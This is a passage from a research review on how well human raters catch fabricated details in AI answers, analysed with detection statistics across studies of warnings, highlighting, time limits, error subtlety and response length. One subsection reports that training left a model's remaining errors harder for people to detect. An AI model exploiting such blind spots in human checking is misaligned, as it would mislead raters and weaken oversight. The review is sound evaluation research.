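The summaries give no false-alarm rate, so it is hard to know what went wrong. Physicians who catch a third of the errors and needlessly correct 5% of the sound drafts would have a d′ of about 1.22, close to the estimate for the Prolific raters. If they needlessly corrected 20%, it would be 0.41. In the first case, the physicians can tell good drafts from bad but are too willing to send drafts as they are, and a stronger instruction to be suspicious might help. In the second case, that instruction would mostly produce more needless corrections.

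Biro and Ratwani suggest that people monitor a system less closely when it is usually right. The AI was right in 14 of the 18 drafts here. Their explanation is plausible and fits the research on rare targets, but all 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts, so the study can't show whether they would have been more careful with drafts written by a colleague.

People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course covering the critical evaluation of AI output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group got the leading diagnosis right in 76.1% of cases, compared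 with 90.5% for the group given unaltered recommendations.

If the bad advice affected only the three cases it concerned, and all six were equally difficult, accuracy on those three was about 62%. Most physicians therefore resisted each error, a much better result than in the message study. They had 75 minutes for six cases and made their own diagnoses instead of approving a finished text. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

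### Highlighting risky passages

A tool can mark the sentences that most need checking instead of giving a verdict on the whole answer. *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 annotators, using answers about a fictional company so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Most answers contained one or two planted errors. Annotators had five minutes to answer three multiple-choice questions about each answer and could open the source documents.

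| Display | Questions answered correctly | Source views per 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% | – |
| One colour for all suspect sentences | 84.4% | – |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% | 12.25 |
| Two colours plus written explanations | 86.9% | 9.08 |

All three kinds of highlighting helped. The differences between them were small enough to be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that two colours are better than one or that explanations are useless. Annotators still tended to rank the richer displays as more useful. They also opened the sources less often when they had explanations. The evidence for that difference is weak, but it again suggests that explanations partly replace checking.

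The highlights were unusually accurate. The detector, GPT-5, had flagged all 104 planted errors and only 19 of 501 supported sentences. To test the effect of bad highlights, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels on 10 of 20 further answers. Annotators got 78.6% of the questions right on those 10 and 90.0% on the other 10. The lower score is about the same as their score without highlighting, but the comparison is rough because the answers were different and the tests were given in a fixed order.

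AI suggestions have also helped people find errors that earlier annotators had missed. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), a language model listed as many possible errors in a set of summaries as it could, and annotators decided which were real. This raised the number of recorded errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that an existing dataset had labelled consistent with their sources, 128 contained errors. When two annotators judged the same 150 examples, they agreed 88% of the time, although that figure counts any bad suggestion they both accepted as agreement.

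Highlights make it harder to measure how well raters detect errors, because a rater who flags a highlighted sentence may have recognised the error or just followed the highlight. If researchers leave some planted errors unhighlighted and highlight some true sentences, they can calculate separate hit and false-alarm rates for highlighted and unhighlighted text.

### Time limits

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022), 760 Americans judged whether news headlines were true. Half could take as long as they liked, and half had six seconds per headline. The time limit lowered estimated sensitivity from 1.44 to 1.17 and accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%. Both groups leaned towards calling headlines false, and the time limit didn't detectably change that.

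The six-second limit was mild for this task, since the median response in a pilot without a limit took 6.9 seconds. Participants were also judging on impression, and time pressure may reduce accuracy less for that than for judgments that require a search.

A time limit determines how much of an answer raters can check if they look things up. The first-wave raters in the Google DeepMind study averaged about 2.4 minutes per sentence. If each fact took that long, checking all 41 facts in one of PerplexityAI's biographies would take more than an hour and a half. A rater with ten minutes could check four of them. If the biography contained one wrong date, whether the rater found it would depend mostly on which four facts they chose.

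Even a generous time limit can distort the results. In Kamei and colleagues' study, annotators exceeded the five-minute limit on 105 of 960 trials. Researchers who need a limit can run a pilot without one, set the limit well above the typical time, and report unfinished items separately instead of counting them as misses.

### What the choices cost

The hours below are rough estimates of the labour each method takes, based on the Google DeepMind figures. They assume 5.5 ratings per sentence, at about 25 ratings an hour without assistance and 15 with evidence.

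| Method | Rater hours for 1,918 sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on every sentence | about 420 | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker alone | 0 | 87.7% |
| AI, with raters on the 280 doubtful sentences | about 60 | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters seeing the AI's evidence | about 105 | 91.3% |

For someone who needs accurate labels, asking a crowd to check everything is the worst choice in the table. Evidence takes another 45 hours and adds at most two points, and some or most of that gain probably came from practice. Keeping the same raters for longer may be a better use of the money than a bonus or a more elaborate assistant. Today's models are stronger than the one in this study, so ordinary raters can probably correct an AI on a smaller share of sentences, and the people worth paying to check those sentences are increasingly those with proven skill.

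A study of what preference raters miss should copy the raters, time limits and tools of the real job, even though this makes the raters look worse. The contractors whose rankings train the reward model compare several answers in a few minutes, and they will miss fabrications that a specialist with an hour and a set of quotations will catch. Adding a second group with unlimited time and good evidence would show how many of the misses better working conditions could prevent.

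## Testing how subtlety affects detection

The Prolific raters who agreed with the truth label 75.1% of the time were judging whatever errors Gemini happened to make. They would have scored higher on cruder errors and lower on subtler ones, so a detection rate is hard to interpret unless the study also reports how subtle its errors were. The best way to measure the effect of subtlety is to vary it deliberately and keep everything else the same.

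### What makes an error subtle

*Distance from the truth* is easy to measure for numbers and dates. Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in 2020, so a biography that says 2023 is off by three years, and one that says 1923 is off by 97. For names and other words, the nearest equivalent is how close the wrong word is in meaning to the right one. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gives the example of Snoopy, the dog in *Peanuts*. Many people overlook the mistake in a question that calls Snoopy a cat, but they are more likely to notice it if the question calls him a mouse.

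*Plausibility* is how believable the false version seems to someone who doesn't know the fact. A false version can be plausible even at a large distance from the truth. For example, swallowed gum, a topic in one of the experiments below, normally passes through the body within days. An answer that says it takes seven years is much further from the truth than one that says two weeks, but it might fool more people because many of them heard it as children. Researchers can measure plausibility by showing both the true and false versions to people who don't know the answer and asking which is true. If they pick the false one half the time, the wording doesn't help them tell which is true.

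Detection also depends on the share of the answer that is changed. A wrong date may affect one fact in forty, while a false central claim usually comes with false supporting details, each of which gives raters another chance to notice the fabrication.

Some researchers instead define subtlety by how often people miss the error. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, had 40 volunteers look for a single wrong word in AI-written descriptions of pictures, giving them 15 seconds for each. Five people judged each description. An error counted as "obvious" if at least four of them found it, and "elusive" if at most two did or if three found it slowly. For one picture, all five noticed that the sky was not "cloudless", but only one noticed the mistake in a claim that a boat was made of wood. The median response to the boat claim took 2.3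 seconds, so most people hardly checked it.

This definition is useful for sorting errors, but it can't show that subtle errors are harder to catch, because it defines subtlety by how hard errors are to catch. Five judgments are also very few, so an error that 60% of people would catch has a 34% chance of ending up in the obvious group and at least a 32% chance of ending up in the elusive one.

### Missing an error in something you know

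Raters who know a fact often fail to reject a false version of it. When people hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most answer "two", including many who know that the story is about Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews the research on this "Moses illusion". In the original 1981 experiments, people who had the relevant knowledge still gave such answers 52.3% of the time. Moving the wrong name to the front of a statement and asking whether it was true or false lowered the figure to 26.5%. More people missed the error when the wrong name was closer in meaning to the right one, and nobody missed it when the name was "Nixon".

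Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a wrong name or term. The options always included "can't say", and the instructions explained that some questions had no answer. Students chose that option for 39% of the faulty questions and 11% of the sound ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1. They answered 49% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong. Some students probably didn't know the correct name or term, since a separate group could supply it only about 70% of the time. In later experiments, paying for correct answers only slightly reduced how often people missed the wrong details.

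The usual explanation is that readers check whether a sentence roughly matches what they remember, and "Moses" matches well enough. If so, asking raters about one claim at a time should help them notice errors they know enough to recognise, but it won't help with the rest.

### The psychometric function

Researchers who study the senses vary the brightness of a light or the loudness of a tone and plot how often people detect it. They call the curve a psychometric function. For fabricated details, the horizontal axis is the size of the error and the vertical axis is the hit rate or d′.

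In the simplest version, each unit of error adds the same amount of suspicion:

$$H(x)=\Phi(ax-t), \qquad d'(x)=ax$$

Here $x$ is the size of the error, $a$ is the suspicion that each unit adds, and $t=-z(F)$ is the rater's threshold. Suppose the errors are wrong dates and $a$ is 0.1 per year. Two raters with this sensitivity but different thresholds would produce these hit rates:

| Error in the date | d′ | Hit rate, 10% false alarms | Hit rate, 30% false alarms |
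|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.5 | 22% | 49% |
| 10 years | 1 | 39% | 68% |
| 20 years | 2 | 76% | 93% |
| 40 years | 4 | 99.7% | nearly 100% |

The cautious rater catches half the errors once they reach 12.8 years, and the suspicious rater once they reach 5.2 years. The two are equally sensitive, though, since d′ reaches 1 at ten years for both. That size, $1/a$, is a better figure to report than the size at which a rater catches half the errors.

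To estimate the curve, the researcher needs five or six error sizes, including zero, which gives the false-alarm rate. The researcher writes a version of each text at every size, shows each rater only one version of each text, and fits $a$ and $t$ with a probit regression of the yes/no verdicts on error size. A pilot should confirm that attentive readers nearly always catch the largest errors and hardly ever catch the smallest, because data from only the middle of the curve are a poor guide to its ends. Raters who skip a sentence will miss even a large error in it. If that happens 15% of the time, the hit rate levels off at 85%, and a model without such a ceiling will underestimate $a$.

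Dong and colleagues applied the same logic to language models. They fitted a curve showing how often a model chose to act at each value of a numerical score for the situation. They took the curve's slope as the model's sensitivity and the score at which it acted 50% of the time as its criterion.

Factual errors are harder to grade by subtlety than lights are by brightness. If people catch the false claim that swallowed gum stays in the stomach for two weeks more often than the myth that it stays for seven years, detection falls as the error gets further from the truth, and plausibility would be a better measure of subtlety than distance. A single scale also doesn't suit every subject. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested automatic detectors on errors graded from 1 to 3 in severity. The detectors did better on more severe errors in every subject,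 but at level 3 their best AUC was 0.92 for mathematics, 0.75 for history and 0.65 for counting.

### Genuine, minor and major

The most direct test of subtlety in written answers compares only three versions of each answer. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer 54 TruthfulQA questions correctly and checked the answers by hand. They then had it rewrite each answer twice, once with a subtle fabrication (the minor version) and once with a conspicuous one (the major version). For a question about the colour of the sun from space, the genuine answer is white, the minor fabrication is pale violet and the major one is neon green.

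The participants were 419 Americans on Prolific. Each saw 18 answers, six of each kind, and never two versions of the same answer. They rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. About half of them saw, with every answer, a warning that the responses might contain inaccurate information.

| Answer | Warning | Mean rating | Rated inaccurate | Unsure | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | No | 3.98 | 8.6% | 18.9% | – |
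| Genuine | Yes | 4.00 | 8.0% | 19.9% | – |
| Minor | No | 3.29 | 25.3% | 24.6% | 0.70 |
| Minor | Yes | 3.13 | 31.8% | 22.5% | 0.93 |
| Major | No | 2.56 | 48.4% | 24.3% | 1.32 |
| Major | Yes | 2.30 | 57.4% | 19.9% | 1.59 |

The false-alarm rates are the shares of genuine answers left after subtracting the correct and unsure verdicts, and the d′ values are calculated from them. Both pool all raters' verdicts, so they describe the group rather than any individual.

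Without a warning, participants did better than guessing, although Nahar and colleagues describe their detection rates as at or below chance. Someone who guessed would call genuine and fabricated answers inaccurate equally often, but participants called answers with minor errors inaccurate about three times as often as genuine ones. Their reluctance to call anything inaccurate kept the hit rate low. Even so, they were only about half as sensitive to minor errors as to major ones.

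Participants could also click "like" or "dislike" before rating accuracy. They liked 71% of genuine answers, 52% of those with minor errors and 34% of those with major errors. The warning made participants dislike fabricated answers more often but did not significantly reduce how often they liked them.

### Sharper judgment or a lower threshold?

The warning appears to have done more than lower people's threshold for calling an answer inaccurate. The hit rate on minor errors rose from 25.3% to 31.8%. Under the equal-spread model, a threshold shift large enough to cause that rise would also have raised false alarms from 8.6% to about 12%. False alarms were 8.0%, and the average rating of genuine answers did not fall. It could have fallen, because participants were unsure about almost a fifth of the genuine answers, and a more suspicious person could easily have called those inaccurate.

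The warning therefore seems to have improved sensitivity, perhaps because people read more carefully, but the size of the gain is less certain. If "unsure" also counts as a flag, d′ rises only from 0.60 to 0.69 for minor errors and from 1.20 to 1.33 for major ones, which could be chance. Much of the warning's effect was to move people from "unsure" to "inaccurate" on fabricated answers without changing their verdicts on genuine ones.

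In the Canadian experiment on AI-literacy videos, by contrast, participants became more suspicious of true and false news alike. The results may differ because careful readers can work out that the sun isn't violet, but can't tell from a headline whether an event took place. If so, warnings should help raters catch errors they can recognise, and otherwise only add false alarms.

### Adding a search engine

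For *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), Nahar and colleagues recruited 560 people and gave each of them nine answers, of which three were genuine, three had minor errors and three had major errors. One group had no search results, another saw results the researchers supplied, and a third searched on its own. In the group without search results, the mean ratings were 3.98 for genuine answers, 3.66 for answers with minor errors and 3.01 for answers with major errors.

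Dividing the gaps between these means by the spread of the ratings puts them on a scale that resembles d′:

$$\frac{3.98-3.66}{0.70}\approx 0.46, \qquad \frac{3.98-3.01}{0.81}\approx 1.2$$

With search, the gap for minor errors roughly doubled, to between about 0.8 and 1.0. Search seems to have helped most with the errors that were hardest to detect by reading alone. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking ("need for cognition") did better with major errors but not with minor ones, which fits the idea that thinking harder can't replace looking something up.

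The spreads in the formula are those of participants' averages over three answers, so these gaps are not the d′ of a single judgment. Averaging cancels some of the noise in individual ratings, which reduces the spread and makes the gaps larger. If all the variation came from that noise, the spread of single ratings would be √3 times as large, and the gaps would shrink to 0.27 and 0.69. The gaps would stay the same if all the variation came from some people rating more generously than others. For a randomly chosen person rating one answer, the gap for minor errors without search is therefore between 0.27 and 0.46. Calculating d′ for individual raters would require the individual ratings.

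People in both search groups thought less of the AI system, apparently because they had found out how often it was wrong. The researchers also suggest that the extra reading put people off, since nobody had a personal reason to want the right answer.

The two experiments show that a label like "minor" is imprecise. Without help, raters gave genuine answers an average of 3.98 in both experiments, but they rated answers with minor errors 0.69 points lower in 2024 and only 0.32 points lower in 2025. If a study reports detection of "minor hallucinations" without publishing the items, readers cannot tell which experiment it resembles.

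### Problems with the test answers

The fabricated answers in the 2024 experiment differed from the genuine ones in tone as well as in facts. The minor version of the sun answer opens with "Surprisingly", and the major one mentions a "closely guarded secret" and recent revelations. GPT-3.5 was instructed to change small details or add an exciting twist, which explains this wording. A reader who knew nothing about the sun could have become suspicious of the tone. The d′ of 0.70 for minor errors may therefore be too high for a fabrication in neutral prose, such as a changed year.

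The three answers about Napoleon's height differ in how far the height is from the genuine one, how plausible the answer is and how much text was altered, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. The height is 5 feet 6.5 inches in the genuine answer, 5 feet 4 in the minor version and 7 feet 2 in the major version. The minor version also includes the claim that he was notably short for his time, which matches a popular belief, and a story about his nickname.

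The check on the fabricated answers was also weak. Two language models had to agree that each altered answer did not imply the genuine one, but a shorter, true answer could pass too, because it wouldn't imply everything in the genuine answer.

Finally, the researchers avoided obscure topics and chose general-knowledge questions. Participants had probably seen many of the facts before, whereas a rater checking a biography of Teixeira may never have heard of him. That rater's sensitivity to errors of the same size should be lower, possibly close to zero.

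### Checking sentences against pictures

People do much better when they are shown the evidence. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they judged whether AI-written sentences matched pictures. In each of 120 trials, a participant saw a picture for six seconds and then a sentence, one word at a time. Participants judged correctly 84.3% of the time.

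| Kind of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Relation between things in the picture | 90.9% |
| Thing that isn't there | 89.3% |
| Attribute, such as a number or state | 86.2% |

The differences between the three kinds were not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was lower than any of these rates, so participants must have done worse on the correct sentences. If half the sentences contained errors, participants accepted about 80% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.0 and a slight tendency to flag too many sentences.

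The task was easier than checking a biography in several ways. Zhu and colleagues chose pictures so that participants would need hardly any prior knowledge, and sentences with clear errors. Participants had just seen all the evidence, and they read only one sentence, at 0.75 seconds per word. The task therefore mostly tested attention and short-term memory.

In the brain recordings, words that participants recognised as wrong produced a stronger response than correct words, starting within about a tenth of a second. Wrong words that they missed produced no detectable difference from correct ones. This suggests that people usually miss an error because it never strikes them as odd, rather than because they notice it and let it pass. However, each person missed only about seven errors, so the study could have overlooked a small effect.

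### Training can make the remaining errors subtler

The subtlety of a model's errors also changes as the model improves. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers questions about pictures, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its error rate fell from 46.6% to 19.4% on questions involving obvious errors and from 67.3% to 43.2% on questions involving elusive ones. Ten people then looked at 100 errors from picture descriptions the model wrote before training and 100 from descriptions it wrote afterward. They caught 70% of the earlier errors and 60% of the later ones.

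Training removed a larger share of the errors that people find easily, so the remaining errors were harder to find on average. This can happen even if the model has not learned to hide anything. When the researchers instead penalised mistakes more heavily on questions that people found hard to check, the model made fewer elusive errors and people caught 77.2% of those that remained. The comparison covers only false sentences, so it gives no false-alarm rates, and the exact differences are uncertain with 100 errors per model. Still, it gives reason to distrust detection rates measured on older models, whose errors were probably more obvious.

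### Errors that nobody can see without looking them up

For some fabrications, even the most attentive reader has nothing to go on. These are details whose false version fits the rest of the text and sounds as likely as the true one:

- the exact day or year of a minor event, such as Teixeira's citizenship
- a precise figure within the normal range, such as a survey result of 43% in place of 47%
- a citation with a believable title and authors that leads to no existing source
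- a real source with a finding it never reported

A specialist may happen to know the fact, but other raters can't distinguish such errors from true details without help (d′ = 0). More time, higher pay or a warning can change how many of these errors they flag, but they will flag true details of the same kind at the same rate.

An average detection rate is hard to interpret when it combines errors that are visible in the text with errors that aren't. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, Fan and Chang (2026) planted 12 errors in an AI-written report of about 1,200 words and asked students to mark and explain the problems. The 639 students at the main site caught 54% of the errors on average. Four of the errors involved invented or misrepresented sources, and the other eight were faults of logic or conclusions that didn't match the evidence. A careful reader could find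 most of those eight from the text alone, but would have to look up a well-formed reference to learn that its source doesn't exist.

Researchers can sort the items by subtlety beforehand by showing the true and false versions to people without the relevant knowledge or a search engine. For items where these people do no better than chance at picking the true version, the share of fabrications raters catch depends on how often they look details up and how often the search exposes the error. If they look up a fifth of these details and the search exposes the error four times out of five, they will catch 16% of the fabrications this way, and any others they flag will be lucky guesses.

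## Testing how output length affects detection

A rater who has time to look up four details can check a fifth of the claims in a 20-claim answer, but only a tenth of those in a 40-claim answer. Even without a time limit, each extra claim gives the rater another chance to mistake a true detail for a fabricated one. A longer text may also seem more credible. An experiment that only compares short answers with long ones can't separate these effects.

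### One fabrication among twenty claims

Suppose a response makes 20 claims, and a rater judges each of them with a d′ of 2, about as well as people checked single sentences against pictures. The rater flags the whole response if any claim in it arouses more suspicion than the threshold $\lambda$. Barrett and Zobay (2014), in *Attentional Control via Parallel Target-Templates in Dual-Target Search*, give formulas for the equivalent problem in vision, where people look for one tilted rectangle among up to 16. For a response with $n$ claims, at most one of them fabricated, the false-alarm and hit rates are

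$$F_{\text{response}} = 1-\Phi(\lambda)^n, \qquad H_{\text{response}} = 1-\Phi(\lambda-d')\,\Phi(\lambda)^{n-1}$$

The rater accepts a supported claim with probability $\Phi(\lambda)$. To accept a clean response, the rater has to accept all $n$ claims, while accepting one with a fabricated claim requires missing the fabrication and accepting the other $n-1$ claims.

A rater who falsely flags 5% of supported claims catches 64% of fabricated ones at this sensitivity. With 20 claims, the formulas give

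$$F_{\text{response}} = 1-0.95^{20} = 0.642, \qquad H_{\text{response}} = 1-0.361\times0.95^{19} = 0.864$$

The rater flags 64% of clean responses and 86% of bad ones, so d′ for whole responses is only 0.73. The 86% overstates detection because it includes the roughly 22% of bad responses in which the rater misses the fabrication and flags only true claims.

The rater could raise the threshold for flagging a claim. To flag only 5% of clean responses, the rater can falsely flag no more than about one in 390 supported claims. At that threshold, the rater catches 25% of the bad responses.

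Response-level d′ at the stricter threshold is 0.97, although the rater is no more perceptive. The number changes because the highest suspicion in a response doesn't follow a normal curve. The AUC avoids this problem, and there is a simple way to work it out. Put a bad response and a clean one side by side, which makes 40 claims in all. The fabricated claim is the most suspicious of the 40 with a probability of 0.45. Otherwise the most suspicious claim is equally likely to be any of the 39 supported ones, 19 of which are in the bad response. The bad response therefore looks worse with probability

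$$0.45+0.55\times\tfrac{19}{39}\approx 0.72$$

For a single claim, the AUC would be 0.92. The same calculation for other lengths gives this table:

| Claims in the response | Clean responses flagged (5% per claim) | Bad responses flagged (5% per claim) | Bad responses caught if only 5% of clean ones are flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 64% | 64% | 0.92 |
| 5 | 23% | 71% | 40% | 0.82 |
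| 10 | 40% | 77% | 32% | 0.77 |
| 20 | 64% | 86% | 25% | 0.72 |
| 40 | 87% | 95% | 20% | 0.67 |

Raters appear to get better at finding errors as answers get longer if we look only at the bad responses in the third column.

### Independence and complete checking

These figures hold only if the rater judges every claim with equal care and independently of the others, which few raters do with a long text.

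If raters skip claims or get tired, detection will be worse than the table shows. Their impressions of claims in the same response are probably correlated, so false alarms would cluster in fewer responses, and raters would flag fewer than 64% of the responses without fabricated details.

The threshold is unlikely to stay the same as responses get longer. According to Barrett and Zobay, hit rates in visual search fall as displays get more crowded, while the fixed-threshold formulas predict a rise. Researchers explain this by assuming that people become more cautious with more items to judge. A rater who doesn't want to reject two-thirds of good answers would presumably do the same. The fourth column is therefore probably a better guide to real raters than the third, though nobody has confirmed this for text.

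Long natural outputs usually contain more errors, which further complicates tests of length. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that 94.5% of the facts were correct at about 100 words, compared with 90.5% at about 500. If facts were equally dense in both, the longer biographies contained nearly nine times as many errors. The researchers traced the decline mainly to the model running out of facts it could state reliably. An early error made the next fact only slightly more likely to be wrong (a correlation of about 0.1) and had no detectable effect on facts after that. Some of the additional errors in longer biographies may concern obscure details that raters find harder to recognise as false.

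### When there isn't time to check everything

Most raters can't look up every claim. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), experts compared individual facts in AI-written conclusions with the medical reviews they were supposed to summarise. Each fact took about six minutes, and two experts agreed on 69% of them. At that pace, checking 20 claims would take two hours. Checking research reports takes even longer. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of expert work to label 944 claims, or about 25 minutes each, including time spent reviewing the AI agents' objections.

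If a rater looks up $k$ of $n$ claims at random, the chance of including the one fabricated claim is $k/n$. Looking up 4 claims out of 20 gives 20%. A rater can do better by first reading the whole response and then looking up the claims that seem most doubtful. This amounts to setting a threshold that a share $k/n$ of the claims exceed, so the chance of including the fabrication is roughly

$$\Phi\big(d'+z(k/n)\big)$$

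Here d′ measures the rater's first impression, before any search. The formula gives slightly high values for short texts, so the table gives the exact values for 20 claims.

| Claims looked up | At random | First-impression d′ of 0.5 | d′ of 1 | d′ of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 21% | 36% | 72% |
| 4 | 20% | 36% | 54% | 86% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% | 83% | 97% |

A first impression with a d′ of 1 is quite useful for deciding which claims to look up, though it would be a poor basis for a verdict. With four searches, choosing claims this way raises the chance of checking the fabricated one from 20% to 54%. If a search exposes the error four times out of five, the rater catches 43% of fabrications. The searches also reduce false alarms by confirming true claims that merely sounded odd.

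Raters can't rely on impressions to spot a wrong date that sounds as likely as the right one, but they can still choose what to check by the kind of claim. Suppose 5 of the 20 claims are exact dates or citations, and these kinds of claim account for half of all fabrications. Looking up four of those five would cover 40% of fabrications, twice as many as checking four claims at random, even if the rater finds none of the five suspicious. Huang and colleagues used a similar approach for research reports that can contain hundreds of claims, picking 40 per report and favouring those that were important or likely to be wrong.

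Software can instead select which sentences raters read. Kamei and colleagues tested highlights that marked a fifth of the sentences, and those sentences contained every planted error. This is close to a best case, because the model that found the errors had also written the texts.

Checking the riskiest claims makes a rater more likely to find an error, but it distorts the estimate of how often the model makes errors. A random sample gives a better estimate. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge every clause of long summaries, then calculated what the scores would have been from a random half of the clauses. The half-scores ranked the summaries much as the full scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the same order. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the half-scores reuse judgments from the full scores. A rater who checks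 a random half of a response with one fabrication will still miss it half the time.

### Longer explanations raise confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested whether extra text makes an answer seem more credible. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States through Prolific. Each participant received 40 questions with an AI model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

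GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions ranging from high school to professional level, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations the models had written without special instructions. The researchers compared the participants' estimates with the model's confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, it was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was true or false. The AUCs here are based on confidence instead of suspicion, and the d′ values are derived from these AUCs.

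| Model | People's AUC | People's d′ | Model's AUC | Model's d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.32 | 0.751 | 0.96 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.37 | 0.746 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.592 | 0.33 | 0.781 | 1.10 |

People were only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a d′ of about 0.3. The models' internal probabilities separated the two much better, but the explanations conveyed little of that information to readers. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not reliably better at the task.

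The second experiment varied the explanations. Another 179 people saw responses that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some responses contained only this phrase and the answer, a median of nine words. Others added a short explanation (medians of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model) or a long one (64 to 115 words). The researchers balanced the versions across questions, so a longer explanation was no more likely to accompany a correct answer.

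Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. The extra text made them more inclined to accept answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word answers, equivalent to a sensitivity (d′) of 0.14 and 0.25. The data favoured no difference between the two by about four to one.

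A nine-word answer contains no reasons, so any ability participants showed to tell right answers from wrong ones must have come mostly from the question, the answer and their own knowledge. The AUCs were probably lower than in the first experiment because the confidence phrases strongly influenced people but were unrelated to whether the answer was right. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's AUC rose above its level in the first experiment for all three models.

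The participants had little other information to judge by. On the multiple-choice questions they also had to give their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the AI's. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on the same questions. The researchers told participants not to look up the trivia answers. Raters with a search engine should do better, and the models are now several generations old, so the exact AUCs are weak evidence of how well raters would do today. The effect of length on confidence seems more likely to persist, because it depends on the reader. But the experiment tested explanations of a single answer, and Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether the results apply to longer open-ended responses.

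### Longer answers from newer models

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing error detection. The researchers showed 24 professionals 15 GPT-5 solutions to reasoning problems. Seven of the solutions had a planted error in the conclusion. The solutions ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length. The d′ values below are calculated from the study's estimated rates.

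| Length | Wrong solutions rejected (95% interval) | Correct solutions accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% | −0.12 |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% | 0.99 |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% | 0.32 |

Friedman and colleagues see a possible "sweet spot" at medium length, but the evidence for it is weak. With only seven wrong solutions across three groups, one or two unusually easy problems could produce the peak. Each problem appeared at only one length, and longer solutions took longer to read. The planted conclusions also contradicted the reasoning before them, so a careful reader could spot the error without knowing any facts.

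Medical answers are a more realistic test of long responses. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The answers averaged 8.1 sections each. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers first rated each answer as a whole on a three-point scale, then judged it section by section. GPT-5 also looked for errors. Where the annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5, medical experts and professional fact-checkers decided whether the section contained an error.

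The overall ratings were a poor indicator of errors. Their correlation with the share of faulty sections was −0.39, where −1 would mean the ratings tracked the errors perfectly. Most answers that had three or more sections and received the highest possible rating contained at least one error.

### Splitting a response into claims

Even when they judged the sections one at a time, individual annotators caught only 20% or 21% of the faulty ones, depending on whether fact-checkers or medical experts made the final judgment. When they did flag a section, they were right 75% to 87% of the time.

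The paper's totals suggest that around 40% of the sections contained an error. If so, the annotators flagged only 2% to 4% of the error-free sections, and their d′ was between about 0.9 and 1.2. They could tell faulty sections from error-free ones to some degree, but they flagged a section only when they strongly suspected an error.

The answer key makes these annotators look somewhat worse than they were. The people who settled the disputes saw comments from both the annotators and GPT-5, and they disagreed with each other fairly often. They sometimes counted missing information or bad citations as errors, although the original annotators had not been asked to check references. Still, the same pattern appeared in MedExpert, another collection of medical answers. Cecil and Freedman gave medical experts a sample of sections that GPT-5 had flagged but the original annotators had passed, and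 the experts found errors in 78% of them.

The case for splitting is stronger for consistency. Krishna and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 120 summaries, most of them around 200 words long, both as a whole and clause by clause. On a 100-point scale, the typical spread between annotators was 14.0 points for whole summaries and 7.8 for clause-by-clause judgments. The largest drop, from 18.5 to 6.8, was for summaries of science fiction stories, where the whole-summary ratings came from an earlier study with different annotators. Averaging many small judgments into a score would be expected to reduce the spread somewhat. A smaller spread also doesn't mean that the annotators found more errors, since three people who accept every clause agree perfectly.

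Claim-by-claim verdicts have another advantage, which is that researchers can combine them sensibly. Take the rater who catches 64% of fabricated claims and falsely flags 5% of supported ones. Suppose two such raters work independently, and a response counts as bad only if both flag the same claim. They agree on 41% of fabricated claims and on 0.25% of supported ones. For a response with 20 claims, the rates are

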